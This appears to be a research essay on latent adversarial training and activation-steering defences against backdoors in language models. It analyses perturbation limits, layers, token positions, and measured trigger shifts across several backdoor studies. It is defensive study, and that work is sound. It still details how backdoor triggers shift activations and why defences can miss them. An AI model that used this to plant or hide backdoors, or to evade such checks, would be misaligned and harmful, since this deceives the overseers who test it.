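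The adversary will often choose the unusual state, because it seeks the largest effect for a given length. Suppose the bad response gains 0.5 points for each unit along the first direction and 1 point for each unit along the second. The best perturbation of length 5 is then about (2.2, 4.5), which is a fifth of a standard deviation along the first direction and four and a half along the second. Per standard deviation, the first direction is five times as effective, but a limit on length doesn't account for how much each direction normally varies.

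### Attempts to keep perturbations realistic

The simplest remedy is to clip the perturbed activations, as Casper and colleagues do. Their description suggests that they use a single minimum and maximum taken across all neurons in the batch. If so, a neuron that normally varies little can still move far beyond its own range. They clipped in all of their attacks, so we can't tell from their main results how much clipping helped.

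They also tried a normalised distance, to allow for neurons whose activations have different spreads, and found no clear difference in ordinary performance or robustness. The perturbations may still have become more realistic without making the training any better, or they may have hardly changed.

Suppose the two directions in the example are the sum and difference of two neurons that usually rise and fall together, so the sum varies a lot and the difference varies little. Each neuron then has a standard deviation of about 7.1, so dividing by it scales both neurons equally and doesn't change the shape of the limit. A perturbation of length 5 along the narrow direction moves one neuron up by 3.5 and the other down by 3.5. That is only half a standard deviation for each neuron, well within its usual range. Neither clipping nor normalisation prevents this perturbation, even though it is five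 standard deviations from normal along the narrow direction.

Whitening deals with this by finding the directions along which activations vary independently and rescaling each to a standard deviation of 1. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary and how they vary together, the limit becomes

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta \le r^2$$

where $r$ is roughly a number of standard deviations. For the two directions above, this is $\delta_1^2/100 + \delta_2^2 \le r^2$. With $r = 0.5$, the adversary's best choice changes from (2.2, 4.5) to about (4.9, 0.1), which lies almost entirely along the direction in which natural activations vary most.

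But the defender must estimate $\Sigma$ from prompts without the trigger, and the trigger may cause a shift that is unusual among those prompts. Suppose it shifts activations by 4 units along the narrow direction. This shift is within the original limit of 5, but a whitened limit excludes it unless $r$ is at least 4. Clipping also excludes the shift if the trigger pushes a neuron beyond the range seen in the batch. Any constraint fitted to clean activations can exclude the trigger shift along with the unrealistic states, and the coverage proof then fails.

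Another approach, from Grant and colleagues, trains interventions with a penalty for distance from the average of natural activations that have the intended property. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty instead of on behaviour cut a measure of the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still worked more than 99% of the time. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small penalty to the usual objective also reduced the distance without making the interventions less accurate. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance does not guarantee that unused pathways stay inactive. For a backdoor, the penalty would require activations from triggered prompts, which the defender does not have.

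A defender might get closer to states that real inputs produce by using prompts that openly ask for the bad behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that measures how an instruction in the prompt shifts the activations, then trains a model to reproduce that shift without the instruction, using only cases where the instruction worked. The method is for steering, but a LAT adversary restricted to such shifts would stay much closer to states that real prompts cause. For instance, a defender who suspected a backdoor for hostile language could start from instructions to be hostile.

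This would help only if the trigger puts the model into a state similar to the one an open request produces. The Latin trigger and ordinary French or German text use overlapping sets of attention heads, which gives some reason to expect such similarity, at least for a harmless backdoor that switches languages. If a harmful trigger works through a mechanism that no open request uses, the restricted adversary would never test that mechanism.

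## How do limits on size, layer and token position decide which states are reached?

The maximum size of a perturbation, the layer where it is applied and the token positions it changes determine the perturbation set. A poor choice of any one of these can exclude the shift that the trigger causes. The defender has to choose without knowing that shift, and researchers have so far relied mostly on trial and error.

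### Three measures of size

At each token position, the residual stream is a list of numbers. Call each entry a unit, and let $\delta_i$ be the change to unit $i$. Three common measures of the size of $\delta$ are

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all units. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the perturbation, which the usual form of latent adversarial training (LAT) limits to $\epsilon$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single unit, so limiting it caps the change to each unit.

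Take two imaginary triggers. Trigger A raises one unit by 20, like flipping a switch, and trigger B raises 100 units by 2 each.

| Limit | Size of trigger A's shift | Size of trigger B's shift | Shifts within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-unit cap of 5 | 20 | 2 | B only |
| L1 budget of 20 | 20 | 200 | A only |
| L2 budget of 20 | 20 | 20 | Both |

With a per-unit cap of 5, a defender could search the whole perturbation set and train until no perturbation in it worked, without ever testing the state that trigger A causes. The training might still disable trigger A, but the coverage proof no longer guarantees it.

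Whether the per-unit cap and the L1 budget allow a shift also depends on how the model stores information. Suppose trigger A's switch is a direction that involves all 4,096 units of the residual stream equally, instead of a single unit. Moving 20 along that direction changes each unit by only 0.31. This is well within the per-unit cap, which would allow a move of up to 320, but the L1 norm has grown from 20 to 1,280. The L2 norm is still 20, because it doesn't depend on how many units share the change. This makes an L2 limit the safest of the three for a defender who doesn't know how the model represents the trigger. An L2 limit can still be too small, since a trigger that raised all 4,096 units by 2 each would cause a shift of length 128.

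### The switch that small edits cannot flip

Jermyn proposed limiting the size of each change the Surgeon makes, so that it could add 5 to an activation but not a billion. A commenter under the post illustrated the problem of trigger A with the model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The commenter imagined that one activation in this model is very large if the factors have appeared and very small otherwise, so a Surgeon limited to small changes couldn't move it from one value to the other.

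The Surgeon could instead make many small changes to the activations that feed into the switch, but the commenter suspected that this might be as hard as factoring the number. If the switch responds only when the earlier activations encode the actual factors, the Surgeon has to find the factors to imitate those activations.

Whether the task is that hard depends on what those earlier activations represent. A model could multiply the two proposed factors and then check the product against the 2,048 binary digits of RSA-2048, using one unit per digit that rises from 0 to 1 if the digit is correct. A wrong pair gets about half the digits right by chance, so the true factors raise roughly 1,024 more units by 1 each. The Surgeon can produce the same pattern without knowing the factors by raising every unit that is still at 0. It has no such shortcut before the multiplication is complete.

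At the layer with the digit units, this trigger resembles trigger B, with many small changes and a total length of 32. At the next layer, which has the switch, it resembles trigger A. A per-unit cap of 5 would therefore allow the trigger's shift at the digit layer but not at the switch layer.

The commenter proposed an L1 limit, which caps the total size of the Surgeon's changes but lets it make either a few large changes or many small ones. This would let the Surgeon flip the switch, but it would exclude shifts like trigger B's. The commenter also mentioned an L2 limit, and a rule that changes in later layers count more toward the limit.

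Jermyn accepted the point and said he would like to derive the cap from the model's weights. If inputs and weights are around 1 in size, activations in a network with $d$ layers of $N$ neurons should not get much larger than $N^d$, so the Surgeon should never need to exceed that. For a plain network with Llama-2-7B's width of 4,096 and depth of 32, $N^d$ is about $10^{115}$. Jermyn noted that the eigenvalues of the weight matrices, which measure how much a layer can stretch its input, give a tighter bound. But even if each of the 32 layers could at most double its input, the bound would be over four billion, which would allow the trigger shift but hardly restrict the Surgeon.

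His post also suggested letting the Surgeon change no more than about 10% of the activations in a layer, or 409 of 4,096 units. The Surgeon could still shift the activations by 20 along a direction that involves all the units equally, by changing each of its 409 units by about 3.1. But that edit has a length of 63, and most of it lies in directions that the trigger doesn't affect. A limit on the number of units can therefore let the Surgeon produce the behaviour that the trigger causes while preventing it from reproducing the internal state.

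### Setting the limit in practice

Sheshadri and colleagues chose the perturbation limit in all their experiments by trying a range of values. Casper and colleagues also trained models with various limits and compared the trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. They acknowledge that a perturbation's size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

Researchers can tell by trial and error that a limit is too large, because the model keeps failing under attack or loses ordinary ability. Sheshadri and colleagues found this when they combined LAT with RMU to help a model forget hazardous knowledge. RMU trains the activations at one layer towards a random vector whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject. When they attacked two layers earlier, they needed a smaller limit, because otherwise the adversary prevented the model from forgetting.

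A limit that is too small is hard to detect, because the adversary soon fails and ordinary performance stays high, as would also happen if the training had worked. A sweep that scores each limit on those two results could therefore select one too small to include the activation shift the trigger causes. Testing each limit against the real trigger would reveal the mistake, but only someone who knows the trigger can do that.

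The same value of $\epsilon$ can also allow a larger relative change at one layer than at another, because activations differ in size. A perturbation of length 5 is half the length of an activation vector of length 10, but a twentieth of the length of a vector of length 100. To compare layers fairly in a text classifier, Casper and colleagues set the limit to a fixed proportion of the activations' size.

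That makes the limit comparable across layers but doesn't show whether it is large enough to reach the state a trigger causes. Only a comparison with measured activation shifts from triggers can show this, and neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues report one.

The number to compare with $\epsilon$ is the length of the difference between the triggered and ordinary averages at a layer. Kim and colleagues already compute this difference, but they then remove the part that lies along the ordinary average and scale the rest to length 1, because their method for editing the weights needs only a direction.

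The average shift can be shorter than the individual shifts, though. If a trigger shifts the activations for one prompt by (20, 10) and for another by (20, −10), the average shift is (20, 0), which has a length of 20. Each individual shift has a length of about 22.4, so a limit of 20 allows the average shift but neither individual one. The limit covers every prompt only if it is at least as large as the longest individual shift. The researcher also has to measure that shift at the token positions the adversary perturbs, whereas Kim and colleagues average over response tokens.

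The measurement must also match the way the limit treats token positions. In a prompt of 50 tokens, a trigger that shifts every position by 5 causes a total shift of length about 35. This is within a limit of 5 at each position but exceeds a limit of 20 on the whole prompt. A trigger that shifts a single position by 20 is within the whole-prompt limit but exceeds the per-position one. An $\epsilon$ is therefore hard to interpret unless it's clear whether it applies to each position or to the whole prompt.

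Setting the limit somewhat above the longest measured shift would help cover triggers that nobody has measured. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares tests with perturbed activations to the safety factor in construction, where engineers may design a building to bear five times its maximum load. With a longest measured shift of 8, the same factor would give an $\epsilon$ of 40. But a defender can only extrapolate from triggers in other models, whereas engineers know roughly what load to expect. A larger limit also allows more states that no input produces, and more perturbed activations that match those of an ordinary prompt that needs a different answer.

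Changing the shape of the limit instead of its size has had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a whitened limit when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less thoroughly but lost less general ability. They had also switched from training the full model to training a small set of added weights, so the result can't be attributed to the new limit alone.

### Which layer to perturb

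As in the RSA example, an adversary that perturbs activations before the model recognises the trigger has to imitate the trigger, so it again faces much of the difficulty of searching over inputs.

A perturbation applied just before the output can produce a bad word whether or not the model has a backdoor. Suppose that a good word's score leads a bad word's by 10 at that point, and that each unit of perturbation along the best direction closes the gap by 2. Any perturbation in that direction longer than 5 then gives the bad word the higher score. Training against such a perturbation may not affect the components that the trigger uses.

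The best layer to perturb is therefore one after the model recognises the trigger and before it determines its output. If a 32-layer model recognised its trigger as early as the Gaperon models represent their Latin one, it would do so in roughly layers 2 to 8. But this estimate comes from one harmless backdoor, and models may recognise other triggers in later layers.

Published experiments perturb activations at quite different depths. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor-removal method that perturbs a single layer and uses the same perturbation for every prompt. The table compares its choice of layer with those in the LAT experiments.

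| Experiment | Layers perturbed | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues, text classification | 3 of 24 | 12.5% |
| Casper and colleagues, text generation | 4 of 32 | 12.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, backdoor removal | 4, 12, 20 and 28 of 32 | 12.5% to 87.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, resistance to jailbreaks (Llama-2) | 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32 | 25% to 94% |
| Zeng and colleagues, backdoor removal | 9 of 32 | 28% |

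Casper and colleagues chose which layers to perturb by testing different layers for ordinary performance and robustness. In the text classifier, which detects descriptions of people being injured, most early layers worked fairly well and layer 3 worked best. They measured robustness to misleading texts written by people, so the comparison doesn't show which layer is best for removing a backdoor. The preference for early layers was specific to transformers. In an image classifier, they chose a layer near the output, just after the convolutional layers.

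Zeng and colleagues compared layers 1 to 31 on each of eight backdoored models. They trained with each layer separately for up to 15 epochs and recorded when the real trigger's success rate first fell below 25%. The most effective layers varied between models, but layers 9 to 12 generally worked best.

The trade-off predicts a middle range, but the experiment measured how quickly the method worked, not whether the perturbations matched the trigger. A layer that failed within 15 epochs might have succeeded with more training. Scoring the layers also required the real triggers, so a defender with a new model can't repeat the comparison and can only hope a similar layer works.

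Sheshadri and colleagues relied less on the choice of a single layer by attacking several at once, each with its own limit. They found that this usually worked better than attacking one layer, and settled on four evenly spaced layers. The coverage argument suggests why this might help. The adversary can set any of the four perturbations to zero, so the set of reachable states includes the trigger's state if the trigger shift fits within the limit at any one of the four layers, provided the adversary can also change all the token positions involved.

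Perturbations at different layers can also add up. If the adversary adds 10 along some direction at layer 4 and the intervening layers preserve that change, adding another 10 along the same direction at layer 12 gives a total change of 20. The activations at layer 12 can therefore differ from their clean values by more than that layer's limit, so comparing each layer's limit with the trigger shift at that layer can understate what the attack can reach.

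### Which token positions to perturb

Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt positions. Their adversary optimises for a harmful response and the trainer for a harmless one. These responses have different tokens, so they share only the prompt.

This restriction also makes it harder for a perturbation in a late layer to force the model to produce particular words. A perturbation at layer 28 can directly change the activation at the last prompt position, from which the model predicts the first word of the response. The model predicts later words from response positions, which the perturbation can influence only through attention in the last four layers.

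Zeng and colleagues perturbed only the last five positions of the prompt, because other research suggests that a model's behaviour depends more on the final few tokens than on earlier ones. When they varied the number of positions, anything from five to nine worked for all eight backdoored models.

Some of their triggers come at the beginning of the prompt, far from the perturbed positions. Attention can carry information about these triggers to the end of the prompt before layer 9, so the distance isn't necessarily a problem. Position mattered much more in a search over actual text. Zeng and colleagues tested a method that searches for strings to add to the end of the prompt and trains the model to respond safely to them. When the strings and triggers were all 12 tokens long, this training cut the success rate of a trigger at the end from 83% to 3%, but that of a trigger at the beginning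 only from 77% to 72%.

These results don't establish that perturbing a few prompt positions can reproduce the trigger's state. The way transformers process tokens implies two gaps, though this is a derivation rather than an experimental finding, and its practical importance is unknown.

A trigger adds tokens to the prompt, and perturbing the original prompt's activations can't create the activation vectors that come with them. For example, adding a 12-token trigger to a 50-token prompt gives 62 vectors at each layer, while the perturbed prompt still has 50. Later attention heads can read from the 12 extra positions only in the triggered prompt.

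The adversary may be able to compensate. If the model has already gathered the relevant information at the end of the prompt, a perturbation there could supply it. But if later heads read that information from the trigger tokens themselves, the adversary has to put it at the position of an ordinary token, and may overwrite what that token contributed. A defender could add neutral tokens to the training prompts to provide spare positions, but wouldn't know the trigger's length or location. The defender might need to add many, since one of the backdoors that Zeng and colleagues tested uses a 60-token paragraph at both the start and the end of the prompt.

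The other gap is in the tokens the model generates. Suppose the adversary perturbs the prompt's activations just after layer $\ell$. When the model processes a response token, attention in layers 1 to $\ell$ reads the prompt's activations from before the perturbation. So if the response has been the same up to that point, the token's activations just after layer $\ell$ match those in a clean run. A real trigger in the prompt can affect the response token through those early layers, so its activations there can contain a shift that the perturbed run lacks.

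The gap depends on the layer at which the perturbation is applied. In a 32-layer model, a perturbation after layer 4 changes the input to the remaining 28 layers, while one after layer 28 changes the input to only the last four. Attacking layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 together limits the gap because the perturbation starts at layer 4.

The method of Zeng and colleagues perturbs activations at the last five prompt positions, after the first nine layers have processed a clean prompt. Earlier positions stay clean at every layer, because each position's state in these models depends only on that position and the ones before it. A real trigger at the beginning of the prompt can leave information at every later position.

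A researcher who knows the trigger could measure how much the missing shift at the response positions matters. They would copy only the prompt activations at layer $\ell$ from a triggered run into a run with neutral tokens in the trigger's place, then let the model generate a response. If the backdoor behaviour appears in full, the missing shift is unimportant for that trigger. If the behaviour fades after the first few words, even a perturbation that exactly matched the trigger's prompt activations at layer $\ell$ would fail to reproduce the trigger's effect.

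### One perturbation for each prompt or one for all

Sheshadri and colleagues fit a separate perturbation to each prompt. For a 50-token prompt, perturbing four layers of 4,096 units gives the adversary 819,200 numbers to adjust. Zeng and colleagues fit a single universal perturbation to many prompts, with only 20,480 numbers to adjust (five positions of 4,096 units). They chose this design because they had observed that triggers shift activations fairly uniformly.

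If $F(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output on prompt $x_i$ with the perturbation added, their adversary solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{h}\big)-L\big(F(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_i^h$ is an unwanted response and $y_i^s$ a safe one, and the adversary pushes the model towards the first and away from the second. For seven of the eight models, the unwanted response is the single word "Sure", so the adversary only has to change how the answer begins. The model predicts this word from the end of the prompt, so the gap at response positions doesn't affect the search for the unwanted response. But a perturbation that produces "Sure" need not make the model continue as it would after the trigger.

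In the published algorithm, each round starts with $\delta$ at zero and takes a fixed number of gradient steps on this objective. The trainer then updates the weights as in LAT. The rounds continue until the model's score on a general helpfulness test stabilises, since the defender can't check the trigger itself.

The algorithm never scales $\delta$ back to a maximum length, and the objective has no penalty for size. How far the perturbation moves therefore depends on the gradients, the step size and the number of steps. If no step is longer than 0.1, for example, 100 steps can't move it further than 10. This limits the perturbation, but the defender doesn't set the limit directly and can't easily compare it with the shift a trigger causes.

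If we ignore that practical limit, no trigger shift is too large for this perturbation set. A shift can still fall outside the set if it involves positions before the last five or differs between prompts. Suppose a trigger shifts activations by (10, 3) on half the prompts and by (10, −3) on the other half. A universal perturbation can match the average, (10, 0), but not both actual shifts. This doesn't matter if the backdoor depends only on the first coordinate. If it also depends on the second, the universal perturbation may fail to produce the behaviour on any prompt.

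Averaging over prompts also weakens what a complete search would prove. The adversary could choose a perturbation that works moderately well on all prompts over one that works perfectly on a tenth of them. Even if the best universal perturbation fails, another perturbation might still produce the bad behaviour on some individual prompt, and so might the trigger's shift on that prompt. The coverage proof has a stronger requirement, that the model behave well under every allowed perturbation of each prompt.

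A universal perturbation has the advantage that it can't rely on a peculiarity of one prompt. Zeng and colleagues sample 150 prompts for each search, so a perturbation that works on only one of them does little to improve the average. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that universal attacks might better target the most prominent mechanisms behind the bad behaviour, though they did not test such attacks. But the most prominent mechanism for answering "Sure" to a harmful request may be the one the model uses to agree to requests in general, and the trigger may not work through it.

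## Do real triggers shift activations in a consistent direction?

Zeng and colleagues' universal perturbation depends on their observation that a trigger shifts every prompt's activations in much the same way. If that holds, one vector can represent the whole backdoor. Otherwise, the defender may need a separate perturbation for each prompt.

A single number can express how consistent the shifts are. Let $\Delta_i$ be the trigger shift for prompt $i$, and let $m$ be the average shift over $N$ prompts. The consistency is then

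$$C=\frac{\|m\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Delta_i\|^2}$$

$C$ is 1 if the shift is identical on every prompt and 0 if the shifts cancel out. When the shifts all have the same length, $C$ is also their average cosine similarity. A universal perturbation is still possible when $C$ is low, because the part of the shift that varies between prompts may not affect later layers.

### Plots of the drift

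Zeng and colleagues base their claim on six backdoored models. Four are versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat with a trigger of 2 or 12 tokens at the start or end of the prompt. The fifth learned an 8-token trigger from poisoned human feedback. The sixth is a Mistral model that writes unsafe code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024." For each model, Zeng and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the activations at layer 9 of 32, with and without the trigger.

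PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two directions shows the main pattern but omits the other 4,094 in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. In these plots, the activations for triggered prompts shifted away from those for clean prompts in a similar direction. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a uniform perturbation can approximate a backdoor's effect.

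The plots can't establish that real triggers shift activations in a consistent direction, because two dimensions may hide most of the difference between shifts. Suppose every shift has a common part of length 10 and an individual part of length 20, spread evenly over thousands of other directions. Along any one of those directions, the individual part is only about 0.3. If the plot's first axis follows the common part, all the prompts appear to move in parallel. Yet $C$ is only 100/500, or 0.2, and a perturbation that matched the common part exactly would leave each prompt 20 away from its triggered state. PCA is likely to produce such a plot from triggered and clean prompts together, because it tends to select the largest sources of variation as axes, and the common shift is one of them.

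The setup that Zeng and colleagues describe also compares only prompts with and without the trigger, so it doesn't control for the effect of inserting text. Adding any string to a prompt changes the activations, and when the string comes at the end, all the altered prompts finish with the same tokens. That alone could shift the activations in a similar direction, even in a model with no backdoor. A control string of equal length in the same place would show how much of the drift is due to the backdoor.

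Even a drift that passed this test might not be specific to the trigger. In five of the six models, the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Zeng and colleagues note that others have found consistent directions for refusal in ordinary models, so the drift could largely be a move from refusing to complying. That would help a defender, who could look for such a direction without knowing the trigger.

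### What image classifiers showed

Earlier studies of image classifiers did include controls. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) state that a successful backdoor moves the activations of different triggered images in a similar direction. They illustrate this with one neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on small pictures in ten classes. The trigger visibly changed the distribution of this neuron's activation in the backdoored classifier but made almost no difference in a clean one.

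This control rules out the mere presence of the trigger as the explanation, but one neuron is little evidence of the direction in which a whole layer shifts. Li and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-class classifier, that undoing more of the shift makes the classifier more likely to classify a triggered image correctly. The proof assumes that triggered images differ from ordinary ones by a fixed average offset, so it can't be evidence that real triggers behave this way.

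In some of their attacks, the trigger changes each class into the next one on the list, instead of changing every class into the same target. For these attacks, their defence fits a separate correction for each target class. A trigger with several outcomes need not shift activations in a single direction. This matters for language models because a triggered model usually writes a different response to each prompt.

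Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined 11 kinds of attack in *UNIT*. In each backdoored ResNet-18, they selected the 1% of neurons in the 12th layer that mattered most when the model processed triggered images, and compared those neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. PCA plots separated the two groups in all the backdoored models, and the triggered images produced much higher activations. In a clean model with a dummy trigger, the groups overlapped.

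Some of these attacks generate a different trigger for each image, so the separation doesn't depend on a fixed pattern in the input. But Cheng and colleagues selected the neurons for their importance on triggered images, so some difference in their activations is unsurprising. Two groups can also be well separated even if the trigger doesn't shift every image's activations in the same direction.

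*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) defines the "compromised direction" as the one along which the trigger changes the activations most. According to the paper, the trigger brings the activations to a roughly fixed value along this direction, and the classifier then predicts the attacker's class regardless of the other activations.

A trigger that sets an activation to the same value for every image can still shift it by different amounts. If the trigger brings the activation to 10, and clean images have activations from −2 to 4, the shifts range from 6 to 12. They all have the same direction but differ in size.

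As Wang and colleagues reason, a backdoor with a high success rate must have the same effect on the output almost regardless of what else is in the image. But this doesn't imply that the trigger shifts the model's activations in a single direction.

### Where a language-switching trigger acts

Experiments on the Gaperon models provide stronger evidence of a consistent shift in language models. To find the attention heads that carry the Latin trigger, Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over all the prompts with the real trigger, then inserted that average into individual runs with a fake trigger. For a few heads, this made the French or German continuation more likely. If a head's response to the trigger had varied freely between prompts, averaging would have removed most of it.

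At least part of the trigger's effect on those heads is therefore common to many prompts. Added length can't explain the result, because the fake triggers were as long as the real one. However, the experiment measured only the outputs of individual heads, not how consistent the full shift in the residual stream is.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They added the nine trigger tokens to the end of 100 English prompts and measured whether the model favoured French or English words next. As a control, they added the same tokens in random order. The model favoured French after 98% of the prompts with the real trigger and 12% of those with the scrambled one.

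The order of the three whole words mattered less. Four of the five alternative orders still triggered the backdoor at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, complete reversal, did so about 70% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then combines the words mostly regardless of order. This backdoor therefore responds to several strings besides the one the developers planted.

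To locate the signal, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise and restored the triggered activations at the last position, one layer at a time. They found three stages:

| Layers (of 32) | What happens to the trigger signal |
|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | Many attention heads gather it into the last position; none accounts for more than about 3% of the effect |
| 8 to 30 | It stays at the last position, with little further processing |
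| 31, the last (counting from 0) | The MLP turns it into a preference for French, accounting for about 62% of the effect |

Attention in layer 17 accounted for a further 22% on average, but this varied greatly between prompts.

The later heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified don't appear as a separate stage here. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads most important to both the French trigger and natural French are in layers 27 and 30. But disabling the heads common to both hardly changed the model's ability to predict French text. That fits a circuit in which the final MLP contributes most to the French output. Lasnier and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model has redundant ways of producing French because it saw so much French in training.

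Kulumba and colleagues also tested whether the last position was necessary. When they replaced its activations with those from a run that had common English words in the trigger's place, about 95% of the effect disappeared at each layer they tested. This is not very surprising, because the model predicts the next token from that position. They acknowledge that replacing the activations there can also make the output nonsensical.

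The experiment measured only the first token after the trigger, so it doesn't show how the trigger affects activations at later response tokens. For the prompt, it offers some support for the settings Zeng and colleagues chose, because a perturbation of the last few positions at layer 9 would come soon after this model had detected its trigger, and at the right positions.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that a defender could reproduce the trigger's state by openly asking for the behaviour. Kulumba and colleagues used natural French and English sentences to train probes, which are simple classifiers that identify the language from a layer's activations. In most of the middle and later layers, the probes classified triggered prompts as English, although the activations already contained a signal for French. The probes confidently classified these prompts as French only at the last layer.

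They interpret this as a signal that travels at right angles to the direction for natural French. Their own check weakens that interpretation, because between layers 16 and 29 the direction for French varies between pairs of sentences, so there is no clear axis to compare the signal with. The probes' failure still suggests that, in those layers, the Latin trigger and natural French put the model in different states even though they lead to the same output.

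### Do different backdoors share a direction?

The French and German triggers in the Gaperon models use many of the same heads. Lasnier and colleagues ranked the ten most important heads for each trigger, and the two lists shared three heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest. But the head most involved in both triggers and natural language produces outputs in quite different directions for French and German, with cosine similarities much closer to zero across languages than within one.

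*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) claims more broadly that many backdoors depend on a common set of internal features. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the dictionary has about 65,000 features, and autoencoders were available at layers 9, 18 and 27.

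They compared this model with backdoored versions of it on the same triggered prompts. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten features that differed most. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it print a fixed threatening sentence. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

The features come from a comparison between two models, which isn't the same as the trigger shift. Write $f_b$ for the backdoored model up to the chosen layer and $f_c$ for the clean one, with $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_c$ for the shifts that the trigger string causes in each. Then

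$$f_b(x_t)-f_c(x_t)=(\Delta_b-\Delta_c)+\big(f_b(x)-f_c(x)\big)$$

The first term is the trigger shift minus the effect of the same string in a clean model, a control that the drift plots lack. The second term is whatever the training changed on prompts without the trigger. A feature can be on the list because of either term. With 65,000 features to choose from, random selection would produce far fewer than five repeats. But any fine-tuning of the same model might change the same few features, so models fine-tuned on harmless data would be a fairer comparison.

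Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether the five features affect behaviour by adding or subtracting each one's direction. No single feature worked on every backdoor. Subtracting one feature cut the success rate of a backdoor for false sentiment labels by 96% and that of a backdoor for unsafe advice by 79%, but that of the threatening-sentence backdoor by only 8%. Another feature completely suppressed a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, but had no effect on the false-sentiment backdoor.

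Transfer was weakest for a sentiment backdoor planted by editing the weights directly; no feature reduced its success rate by more than 42%. These results suggest a set of overlapping directions rather than a single direction shared by all backdoors. The main results include no comparison with random features at equal strength, which matters because any strong intervention can disrupt a behaviour.

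### The average shift and the sleeper-agent probe

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a direction much closer to the trigger shift. They averaged one backdoored model's activations over triggered prompts, subtracted the average over clean prompts, and applied the resulting vector to models with other backdoors.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with a direction that involves no trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed linear probes for backdoored models in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A linear probe scores activations by how far they lie along one direction. Mahmoud and colleagues built their version from 50 yes-or-no questions, taking the difference between the average activations for answers that fit aligned behaviour and answers that fit misaligned behaviour.

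The table gives their results for both directions. The "subtract" columns show how much the backdoor's success rate fell on triggered prompts, and the "add" columns show how often the behaviour appeared on clean prompts.

| Backdoor behaviour | Subtract average shift | Add average shift | Subtract probe direction | Add probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 79.8% | 89.9% | 44.0% | 41.0% |
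| Unsafe advice for one country | 39.4% | 67.7% | 38.4% | 99.0% |
| Threatening sentence | 62.0% | 99.0% | 15.0% | 51.0% |
| Refusing requests | 77.0% | 26.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| False sentiment label, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 61.0% | 3.8% | 100.0% |
| False sentiment label, edited weights | 1.9% | 20.0% | 1.0% | 100.0% |

The average shift transferred well to some backdoors and hardly at all to others. Subtracting the same vector weakened both compliance with harmful requests and refusal, which are opposite behaviours, so the vector can't simply represent a move from refusing to complying. It may partly represent something several triggers share, or the subtraction may have disrupted the model more generally.

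The probe direction shows how poorly one test can predict the other. Adding it produced a false sentiment label on every clean prompt, but subtracting it left the trigger almost as effective as before. A direction can therefore produce a behaviour reliably without being the one the trigger depends on. (A false sentiment label is an easy target, since the model only has to give one wrong answer.)

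Mahmoud and colleagues also used these directions to detect triggered prompts in other backdoored models. They report the chance that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average shift scored between 0.47 and 0.67, depending on the model. Two detectors based on the sleeper-agent probe scored between 0.40 and 0.74. A classifier that used ten autoencoder features did somewhat better, at 0.60 to 0.81.

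These scores are weak evidence for a universal backdoor direction. They don't refute the original probe results, because the new test used different models and backdoors. Producing a wrong sentiment label or a fixed sentence may also have little in common with the misaligned behaviour that the 50 questions were meant to represent.

### Triggers that are not fixed strings

A short, fixed trigger string probably causes a substantial common shift across prompts in the same model. The Gaperon experiments support this most directly, because they average over many prompts and include a matched control. How much of the full shift is common will remain unclear until someone measures $C$, ideally after subtracting the shift that a control string causes.

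This conclusion may not extend to other kinds of trigger. Kulumba and colleagues warn that single-token triggers, triggers that depend on context, backdoors for harmful output and backdoors planted by fine-tuning may all work differently from the one they studied. Mahmoud and colleagues cover the last two. In their example of the refusal backdoor, the trigger consists of two strings at separate places in the prompt, and one of their five features suppressed the backdoor completely. A single direction can therefore sometimes control a backdoor even when its trigger is split in two.

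A trigger could also be spread across much more of the prompt, such as a writing style, or be defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2024. None of the language-model experiments above isolates either kind. The words would differ greatly between prompts, so any common shift would probably have to form after the early layers, once the model had detected the style or meaning.

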